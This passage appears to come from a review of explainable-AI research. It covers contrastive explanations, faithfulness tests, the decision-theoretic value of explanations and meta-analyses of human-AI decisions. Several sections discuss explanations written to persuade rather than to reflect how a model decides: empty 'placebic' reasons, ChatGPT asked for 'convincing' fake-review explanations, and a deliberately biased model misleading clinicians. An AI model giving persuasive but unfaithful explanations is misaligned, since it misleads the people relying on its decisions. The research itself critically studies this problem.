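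What a listener needs also depends on the explanation's purpose. Lombrozo argues that the main function of explanation is learning, but people also use explanations to persuade and to assign blame, and the explainer's purpose can differ from the listener's. In one of her experiments, participants read about an invented flower that bends over because of a chemical in its stem, and whose bending helps spread its pollen. When asked why the flower bends, some cited the chemical and others the pollen. Those who cited the chemical were more likely to expect another flower with that chemical to bend. Explanations therefore shape what people predict about new cases, and those predictions can be wrong. If the lender tells Anna only that her debt was too high, she may conclude that it refuses everyone who owes 14,000 euros, but it approved Carla.

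### Correcting the listener's picture of the model

If an explanation should fill a gap in someone's knowledge, a system could try to compute that gap. In automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, one method for doing this is called model reconciliation. The system keeps both the model it uses to make decisions and an estimate of what the user thinks that model is. When a decision surprises the user, the system looks for the smallest correction to the user's mental model that would make the decision expected.

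Suppose a loan officer at the toy lender misremembers two weights. She thinks each thousand euros of income counts 0.6 points instead of 0.5, and each year in the job 5 instead of 2. She expects Anna to score 0.6 × 40 − 14 + 5 × 3 = 25 and get the loan, so the refusal puzzles her. Correcting only the income weight would lower her estimate to 21, which still means approval, but correcting only the weight for years would lower it to 16, which means refusal. The shortest sufficient explanation is therefore "a year in the job counts 2 points, not 5". The explanation leaves out debt because she already had that right.

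This procedure also deals with the missing foil, because the system derives what the officer expected from her mental model instead of asking her. But it works only as well as the system's estimate of that model, and the system has little information about strangers such as Anna. The procedure also leaves the officer wrong about income. For an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 14 and 3 years in the job, she will now predict a score of 22 and an approval, while the true score is 17. The smallest correction for one case may not be enough for someone who wants to understand the model in general.

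This form of reconciliation also changes only the officer's understanding, bringing it closer to the system's model. That is right if she has misunderstood the formula. But if she thinks the formula is too harsh on people who have recently changed jobs, telling her the correct weight doesn't address her objection.

### Empty explanations

The research so far describes what people look for in an explanation, but people can be content with one that gives them no information. Miller acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that, if the aim is to gain a user's trust, persuading the user that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. That would suit a lender that wants fewer complaints, but the misleading rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment show that such persuasion can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Miller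 later proposed helping people weigh the evidence themselves instead of defending a recommendation.

In 1978, Ellen Langer and her colleagues studied "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but no content. An example from lending is "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." As Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recount in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Langer's team found that people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small. The team proposed that people consider an explanation's content carefully only when something prompts them to. People may notice when an explanation is missing and still be satisfied with an empty one.

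Shymanski and colleagues tested whether such explanations also satisfy users of an AI system, using a task that let the researchers count users' mistakes. They recruited 189 people online and asked them to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lives. The best age depends on a person's lifespan, benefit level and marital status. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One group of 63 received only this feedback. A second group also read placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third read what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without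 help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

In this test, people given actionable explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those given placebic explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between actionable explanations and no explanation was significant for bonus payments (p = 0.036) but not for the error itself (p = 0.073), so the evidence for this comparison is weaker, although according to the abstract actionable explanations beat both alternatives.

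The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction with the agent could not be used to tell useful explanations from useless ones. However, participants who read the empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who read none, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. The study also gives Miller's programme some support, because the researchers used his findings as guidelines for writing the explanations that worked.

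Shymanski and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that disagree on how much placebic (empty) explanations increase trust in machines. Eiband and colleagues found that they raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. Liu found that they increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. A designer therefore can't assume that users will accept an empty explanation, or that they will notice it is empty.

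### Explanations built from users' own beliefs

A more elaborate explanation can match what users believe, yet it may be unclear whether it reflects how the model works. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations for a system that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people, who judged real and fake reviews while thinking aloud. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and distrusted contradictions, excessive detail and repeated urging to buy.

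The researchers turned these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its answer in the interviewees' terms. One explanation was that the reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Then 166 online shoppers compared such explanations with highlighted words in the review, the usual output of an attribution method. Each shopper compared the two for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

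| Quality | Average preference for the written explanation |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The preference is large and consistent, but the six rows are not independent results. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and ratings of trust and help with the decision correlated with both almost as strongly, so participants were mostly expressing one overall opinion. The explanations also differed in more than style, because the highlighted words came from a different classifier.

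Naveed and colleagues measured what people preferred and acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations were faithful. This omission is important because they wrote the instructions to mirror users' reasoning, not to reproduce how the classifier reached its answer. A second set of instructions asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Participants rated the statement that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, as part of understandability, but had no way to know whether it did. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study also can't show how people would react to an equally fluent explanation of a mistake.

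The interviewees' beliefs about fake reviews were not always right. One said she used to think fake reviews were long and polished, but had learned that they aren't always. An explanation that relies on such a belief will sound sensible to people who share it, even if the belief is false or the classifier doesn't use that cue.

### A separate test for faithfulness

Research on human explanation can show which form an explanation should take, but an explanation can have that form and be false. The lender could rewrite its false letter about Anna's credit history to say, "Ben got the loan and you didn't because your credit history is shorter than his." The letter would still be false, but it would fit all four of Miller's conclusions, because it would name a foil, select one cause, avoid statistics and address what she wanted to know.

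Naveed and colleagues therefore propose judging separately whether an explanation fits the model's decision procedure and whether it helps people assess the evidence and dispute the decision. The first judgement can't rely on the preferences of people who don't know the model, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

The contrastive form makes that test easier. If the lender claims that debt separates Anna from Ben, an engineer can give Anna's application Ben's debt, change nothing else and run the model again. Her score rises from 12 to 20 and the refusal becomes an approval. If the engineer adds a longer credit history instead, her score and the refusal stay the same. A developer could test the fake-review explanations by removing all the faults that an explanation cites and checking whether the classifier still calls the review fake. If it does, the cited faults were not needed for the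 decision.

A system should first find the causes that are true of the model and then choose among them by what is unusual, simple or new to the listener. Miller describes this as one option. For systems meant to gain trust, he suggests another, which is to give simplicity and fit with prior beliefs at least as much weight as likelihood. Users would then hear the simple but less likely causes that Lombrozo found people prefer.

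An explainer who chooses only among true causes can still influence the answer by choosing the foil. A lender that always compared refused applicants with people like Ben would tell them about their debts and never have to mention income, yet each letter would pass the engineer's test. An applicant who wants a different answer has to be able to ask for a comparison with Carla.

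## How can the worth of an explanation be measured?

An engineer can check whether the lender's letter to Anna describes the formula accurately, but that check doesn't show whether the letter is useful to her. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar where one speaker had counted nearly 250 properties proposed for judging explanations in 160 publications, often with overlapping names. The usual measures are faithfulness scores, users' opinions, and users' ability to predict the model's output.

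### Faithfulness scores

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two common tests for attribution methods on images, both introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018. In the deletion test, researchers gradually replace an image's pixels with a neutral value such as black, starting with those the method ranks highest, and record the model's output at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The output should then rise early, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

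The results of these tests depend on what value replaces a removed feature. In the toy lender example, SHAP ranks debt first among Anna's features when it compares her with the average applicant, while multiplying the gradient by the input ranks income first. A tester could remove each method's top feature and record how far Anna's score of 12 moves. Replacing the feature with its average, the reference point SHAP used, moves the score by 6 for debt and only 2 for income, so SHAP looks more faithful. Replacing it with zero, the other method's reference point, moves the score by 14 for debt and 20 for income, so the other method looks more faithful.

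The same thing happens with real models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value, and concludes that deletion and insertion scores are currently unreliable. A second problem is that a half-blackened photograph resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the model has lost the information it was using.

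Sarpong and Commey distinguish two other faithfulness scores. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the output when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only the top features remain. SHAP passes another check, completeness, by construction, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that complete scores can still be uninformative. A very poor faithfulness score is a reason to distrust a method, but narrowly beating other methods on one test is weak evidence in its favor.

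### Opinions, predictions and three levels of evaluation

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring what users say separately from what they can do. Researchers can ask people whether they understand a model, but they also need to test users' mental models, because people who overestimate their understanding may use the system too much. Trust and reliance also need to be measured separately. A questionnaire measures reported trust, while reliance is behaviour, such as how often people abandon their own answer when the system disagrees. Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment showed that researchers can't distinguish useful explanations from empty ones by measuring satisfaction alone.

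*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | What happens | At the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users do the real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the formula will decide |
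| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formal property stands in for quality | An engineer computes a deletion score or counts the features an explanation mentions |

Tasks at the human-grounded level include choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, and saying what would have to change to produce a different output. For the application-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.

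Evaluations that use simplified tasks or formal properties are useful only if their results carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want researchers to use formal properties mainly for types of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. They say researchers still need to find out which properties predict success in which applications, and what a simplified task has to preserve from the real one.

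Few researchers have collected the evidence needed to answer this question. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted only 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation method on people. That figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and counted all the others as having no human study. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure of 11% and an earlier survey's figure of one in five, both based on papers at large conferences, are probably closer. A firmer result from Suh, Hurley and colleagues is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that used such phrases had not tested their method on people.

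The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Many consisted only of a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simplified task with the decision it was supposed to represent. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four meals it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

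In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with one kind of explanation in the first half of the session and the other kind in the second half. The rest either saw recommendations without explanations or had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
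|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

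People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations based on similar meals, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations based on ingredients. A designer who followed the second group's preference would have chosen the kind that led to more overreliance, or following the AI's advice when it is wrong. The prediction task would not have revealed this problem, because participants in that task did about equally well with both kinds, even when the AI's explanations were wrong.

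Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task.

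The differences in trust are small, at most a quarter of a point, and the reversal comes from comparing two separate groups of people. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The finding about wrong advice is stronger, because the same 65 people used both kinds of explanation. One task with a simulated AI can show that convenient tests sometimes mislead, but not how often.

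In the second experiment, explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. The experiment alone can't show whether those six percentage points were most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

### Treating an explanation as information for a decision

Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much improvement was possible. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only if it leads to better results in a well-defined task. Anyone who proposes an explanation method should therefore specify four things:

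- The state s is the fact the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- The action a is what the decision-maker chooses, such as whether to do a biopsy.
- The utility u(a, s) is a number for how good each action is in each state.
- The signal v is the information available at the time, which can include the input features X, the model's prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z.

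They also need to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, which they can estimate from past cases with known outcomes.

Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. So a biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 0.5.

The baseline is the best result a doctor could get from the overall rate alone, by treating every patient in the same way:

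Baseline = max over a of Σ over s of p(s) × u(a, s)

Doing a biopsy on everyone pays 0.4 on average and doing none pays 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, one with a disease probability of 0.7 and the other with 0.1. The benchmark is the average result of an ideal reasoner who sees the signal, knows exactly what it implies about the state, and always chooses the best action:

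Benchmark = Σ over v of p(v) × [ max over a of Σ over s of p(s | v) × u(a, s) ]

Here p(s | v) is the probability of state s given signal v. The ideal reasoner does a biopsy on the first group, for an average score of 0.7, and none on the second, for an average score of 0.5. The overall average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 gives a value of information of 0.1. No doctor whose only information is the scan can average more than 0.6, however good the explanation.

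### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Suppose the hospital also has a model that reads the scan and predicts whether the patient is ill, and an attribution method that highlights the part of the scan behind each prediction. Hullman and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 1, that the highlighting is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the scan and the prediction. If R stands for the benchmark with a given set of signals, then

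R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof relies on the method computing Z from X and Ŷ alone. Adding Z can't lower the benchmark, because the ideal reasoner can ignore it. It can't raise the benchmark either, because anyone who has X and Ŷ could compute Z, so it adds no information about the patient. Formally, the result follows from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that if one signal can be produced from another without access to the state, it is worth no more than the other in any decision. By the same reasoning, the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who has the scan.

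The proposition covers LIME, SHAP and most other post hoc methods, but it doesn't show that they are useless. An ideal reasoner knows how often every possible scan goes with the disease, and no doctor knows that. These explanations therefore can't supply new facts about the patient and can help only by making up for people's limits.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation might help. One gets a blurred version of the information, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on a scan until an explanation highlights it. The other understands the probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action. A doctor of this second kind could compare the highlighted area with what she knows about the disease, and follow the model when the two fit. Both kinds need some knowledge of their own. Someone who knows nothing about the scans or the model has no basis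 for judging the highlighting, and would need a direct statement such as "this prediction is right in 70% of cases like this one". In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such statements of uncertainty as explanations.

### Three values of an explanation

The framework defines three values. Hullman recommends working them out in order so that researchers don't run an experiment that has no chance of success.

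The theoretic value, 0.1 in the biopsy example, is the amount by which the benchmark with all the features exceeds the baseline. It is the most a doctor could gain by using the scan instead of ignoring it. The explanation alone may provide part of this value. Someone who saw only the highlighting could still reach 0.6 if it looks different in the two groups of patients, but could do no better than the baseline if it outlines the same organ in every scan.

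The human-complementary value is what the features could add to the information already present in people's own decisions. Take 200 patients, 100 in each group, and suppose that clinicians who have the scan and the prediction but no explanation average 0.53, while those who also have the explanation average 0.57. These choices would produce those averages if the clinicians know nothing else about who is ill:

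| Decision-maker | Biopsies among 100 high-risk patients | Biopsies among 100 low-risk patients | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who knows only the overall rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians without the explanation | 70 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Clinicians with the explanation | 90 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Ideal reasoner with the scan | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |

An ideal reasoner who saw only the decisions in the second row would follow them, since 57% of the patients chosen for a biopsy are ill and only 26% of the others. The clinicians' decisions are therefore worth 0.53, and the human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.53 = 0.07. This calculation measures the information in the decisions, not their quality. Clinicians who biopsied exactly the wrong group would average only 0.3, but an ideal reasoner could reverse their choices and reach 0.6. Such clinicians already extract all the information in the scan,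 so they need a corrected rule rather than more information.

The behavioural value is the difference an explanation actually makes to people, which researchers estimate by giving it to a random half of them. Here it is 0.57 − 0.53 = 0.04. The explanation provided 0.04 of the 0.07 that the clinicians had been missing, so it is fairly effective, though a better one could add another 0.03.

The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation confuses people. It can also exceed the theoretic value. If clinicians rose from 0.45 to 0.57, they would gain 0.12 from a scan worth only 0.1. Hullman and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed study, because the clinicians started below the baseline of 0.5, which they could have reached just by learning the overall rate.

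People sometimes have information that the model doesn't, such as what a doctor learned by talking to a patient. The benchmark then has to include the people's decisions as well as the model's inputs, or it will be too low.

### The chest radiographs

Hullman and colleagues applied these definitions to a public collection of chest radiographs. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, which they inferred from blood tests, and the payoffs have the same form as in the biopsy example. They trained a model to predict the state from the radiograph and explained its predictions using LIME, SHAP, and similar radiographs.

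The radiographs contained information worth about 0.12 beyond what the human decisions already reflected, which Hullman and colleagues consider large, so there was room for explanations to help. But the explanations on their own added little to the human decisions. Most of the possible gain would have to come from helping doctors get more out of the images, and that gain is hard to predict without an experiment.

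The "human decisions" in this example came from a rule that Hullman and colleagues applied to the findings in radiologists' written reports. No doctor took part, so the example does not measure behavioural value. The benchmark is also an estimate. Every radiograph is unique, so an ideal reasoner who had memorised the data would know each patient's condition and score perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar images and treated each group as one signal. Doctors who look at the full image may see details that the grouping discards, so they could beat a benchmark that is meant to be an upper limit.

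Hullman and colleagues have also used the framework to re-analyse two earlier user studies and to audit a language model for signs of toxic training data.

### Choosing the payoffs

All these values depend on the choice of utility function. In one version of Hullman and colleagues' biopsy example, an unnecessary biopsy loses 100 points, a justified one loses none, and doing no biopsy loses 10. A biopsy then makes sense only if the probability of disease is above 90%. The scan in the worked example never shows a probability above 70%, so with these scores it would never change an ideal reasoner's decision, and its theoretic value would be zero.

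Even moderate changes in the scores matter. If doing no biopsy scores 0.4 instead of 0.5, the scan's value rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and if it scores 0.6, the value falls to 0.05. Doctors may well disagree by that much. Hullman and colleagues note that doctors weigh missed diagnoses differently for younger and older patients. The researchers suggest calculating the value for every possible threshold between two actions and reporting the lowest. That is too strict for the worked example, because the scan is useless at any threshold above 0.7, so its lowest value is zero. A hospital would first have to agree on a range of reasonable thresholds.

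### Where the framework fits poorly

Measuring an explanation's worth also requires knowing the right answer in enough past cases. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender in the toy example could therefore calculate what an explanation is worth to its loan officers for loans it granted, but not for applicants it refused, such as Anna.

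Anna's own decision about what to change avoids this problem, because the lender can run the formula on any new application and see the result. For such a case, Hullman and colleagues score an applicant's plan by how close it brings the model's output to the desired one. This score leaves out effort, so if Anna could make up her eight points either by repaying 8,000 euros or by waiting four years, both plans would score the same.

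Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations mainly when nobody can fully specify the problem. For example, a lender may want its model to be fair without being able to define fairness completely or list every bias in advance. An explanation could then reveal something that nobody had thought to include in the utility, and a calculation based on that utility would leave out the value of that discovery.

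One reader of Hullman's post gave examples in which such an explanation would even count as harmful under the calculation. In one, a loan officer learns that a model rejected an applicant because she is transgender and therefore has less job security, and approves the loan anyway. If the utility depends only on repayment, the explanation may have made the decision worse. Hullman replied that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. She added that most vague research on explanation doesn't seem to be about such cases, and that the researchers struggle to state a goal even when a clear one is available.

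Another reader argued that doctors who are legally responsible for a decision may reasonably refuse to use a system they can't examine, even an accurate one. An explanation that persuaded them to use it could be worthwhile even if it made the system slightly less accurate. The framework could include this benefit by treating the choice to use the system as part of the decision, but an experiment that gives every participant the system would not measure it.

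Stumpf and colleagues consider task performance and reliance irrelevant to auditing. To understand the system, an auditor needs faithful and stable explanations that cover as many cases as possible. An audit can be written as a decision, such as whether to certify the lender, but only if its criteria are settled in advance. They also distinguish informational fairness, which concerns whether the people involved receive enough accurate information about a process in a form that suits them. A refusal letter could meet that standard even if Anna never applied for another loan, in which case its behavioural value would be zero.

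## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

Whether explanations improve decisions depends partly on the comparison. A loan officer who sees a model's score and the reasons for it may decide better than an officer with no model, but no better than one who sees only the score. She may also do worse than the model alone. Researchers have measured all three differences in many experiments and pooled the results in meta-analyses, which give more weight to more precise experiments.

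### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the pool contains 370 effect sizes, which Hullman and colleagues mistakenly cite as 370 studies.

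*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on classification tasks with right and wrong answers. This meta-analysis isolates the effect of explanations better because it compares people who received AI advice and an explanation with people who received only the advice.

Both meta-analyses give their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated the top two figures in this table, and Haag the bottom two.

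| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against whichever does better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with AI and explanations against people alone | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI and explanations against people with AI only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

AI advice clearly helps people. But on average, a person and an AI together perform worse than whichever of them does better alone. The second row shows this difference, called human–AI synergy, as a negative number.

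Synergy was positive (0.46) when people were better than the AI at the task, and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

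Explanations are supposed to help people make that judgement, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy between conditions with and without them, and suggest that researchers give the subject less attention. Because they compared conditions from experiments with different tasks, models and participants, they could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Haag found in a more direct comparison. Haag's g of 0.09 is less than one percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points.

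The true gain may be smaller still. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for flaws such as unclear group assignment or the removal of participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where the gain was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. However, only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk, and no such pattern appeared in the comparison with people who had no AI.

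The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect of feature attribution was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it works better than the other two.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task and how well the explanation fits it. This is plausible, but another of Haag's results suggests that the effect is small in most settings. After Haag removed five unusual comparisons out of 68, the average gain was 0.10, and the share of variation between comparisons that chance would not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Removing outliers always makes results look more alike, so this check cannot show which interpretation is right.

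Neither meta-analysis shows what happens when people work with a conversational language model. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, and Haag included only the three types of explanation above. About a tenth of Vaccaro and colleagues' effect sizes came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. Average synergy in those tasks was positive (0.19), but the confidence interval included zero.

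### Why heatmaps helped people spot fake reviews

An average can also hide why explanations help in one experiment and not in another. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, reported one of the larger gains. They asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the reviews came from real guests and half from paid writers posing as guests. A simple classifier was right about 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

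| What the workers saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the verdict alone. That looks like a success for feature attribution, until one asks how the workers used it. In a two-way choice, rejecting the AI's verdict means giving the opposite answer. If people follow the AI in a share t of cases, and do so equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

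Accuracy = t × 0.87 + (1 − t) × 0.13

Workers who saw the heatmap followed the AI in 78.7% of cases. At that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%, close to the 72.5% they achieved. So the heatmap could have produced nearly all of its benefit by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them recognise the AI's mistakes. Lai and Tan found that workers followed correct verdicts somewhat more often than wrong ones, but this difference was not statistically significant with the heatmap.

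They also tested a heatmap that highlighted words at random. People who saw it followed the AI in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw only the verdict. Hullman and colleagues later reanalysed the data and estimated that the real heatmap raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, the similar reviews by 8 and the random heatmap by 7. Which words were highlighted therefore accounts for perhaps three of the real heatmap's ten points, and the intervals around the two heatmap estimates overlap. But people followed the AI significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, so its content had some effect.

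A stated accuracy figure can be as persuasive as a heatmap. When Lai and Tan falsely told workers that the AI was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, the workers still followed it more often than workers who received no accuracy figure. This effect disappeared when the message added that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times". A plain statement of reliability may be a good alternative to an explanation, but its wording needs testing too.

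### Why explanations added nothing to sentiment judgements

Making people more likely to follow an AI's advice helps when the AI is much better than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was much better than the people in earlier experiments where explanations had improved people's decisions. In every case they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than people did with its help. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people with explanations were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

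Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations from either the AI or human experts. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also covered its second choice. An adaptive version explained the second choice only when the AI was unsure.

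People and AI together did better than either alone in all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In a pilot with 150 workers, this pattern was weaker when the highlighting also marked words that counted against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a beer review that starts favourably and ends unfavourably. Someone who sees only the first sentence highlighted can easily stop reading there.

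The cancellation follows from the design. When a person and an AI disagree in a two-way choice, exactly one is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of their disagreements, so a person who defers to the AI more often without knowing when it is right will be no more accurate on average. In Lai and Tan's task, however, people were hardly better than chance, so deferring was nearly always a good idea.

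Hullman and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the useful information people were already using. In the fake-review task, participants' decisions without explanations reflected only about a fifth of the information an ideal reasoner could have got from the reviews. The heatmaps and similar reviews contained a substantial part of what was missing. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and the explanations in the sentiment task contained almost no information that participants' decisions did not already reflect. Their estimated effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Hullman and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

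This account shows where there was room for improvement but doesn't fully explain why people improved. The random heatmap gave people little information about whether a review was fake, yet it raised their accuracy by 0.07. Greater reliance on an AI that was more accurate than they were explains that gain better than information does. The reanalysis also has a practical weakness, because Hullman and colleagues had to regenerate the explanations from Lai and Tan's description when the original fake-review data did not include the ones participants saw.

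### What happens when the advice is wrong

If explanations mainly make people more likely to follow an AI's advice, they will be least useful when that advice is wrong. Regulators have nevertheless recommended explanations as a safeguard against AI mistakes. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and others tested this safeguard in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

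The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six more patients with an AI's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased model for the other three. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

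| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced this loss by about 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit or a small additional harm. Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any AI. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

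Experiments that leave out wrong advice can make explanations look much more helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the system's diagnosis was correct. An explanation that merely persuaded clinicians to agree would have improved accuracy in that experiment. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

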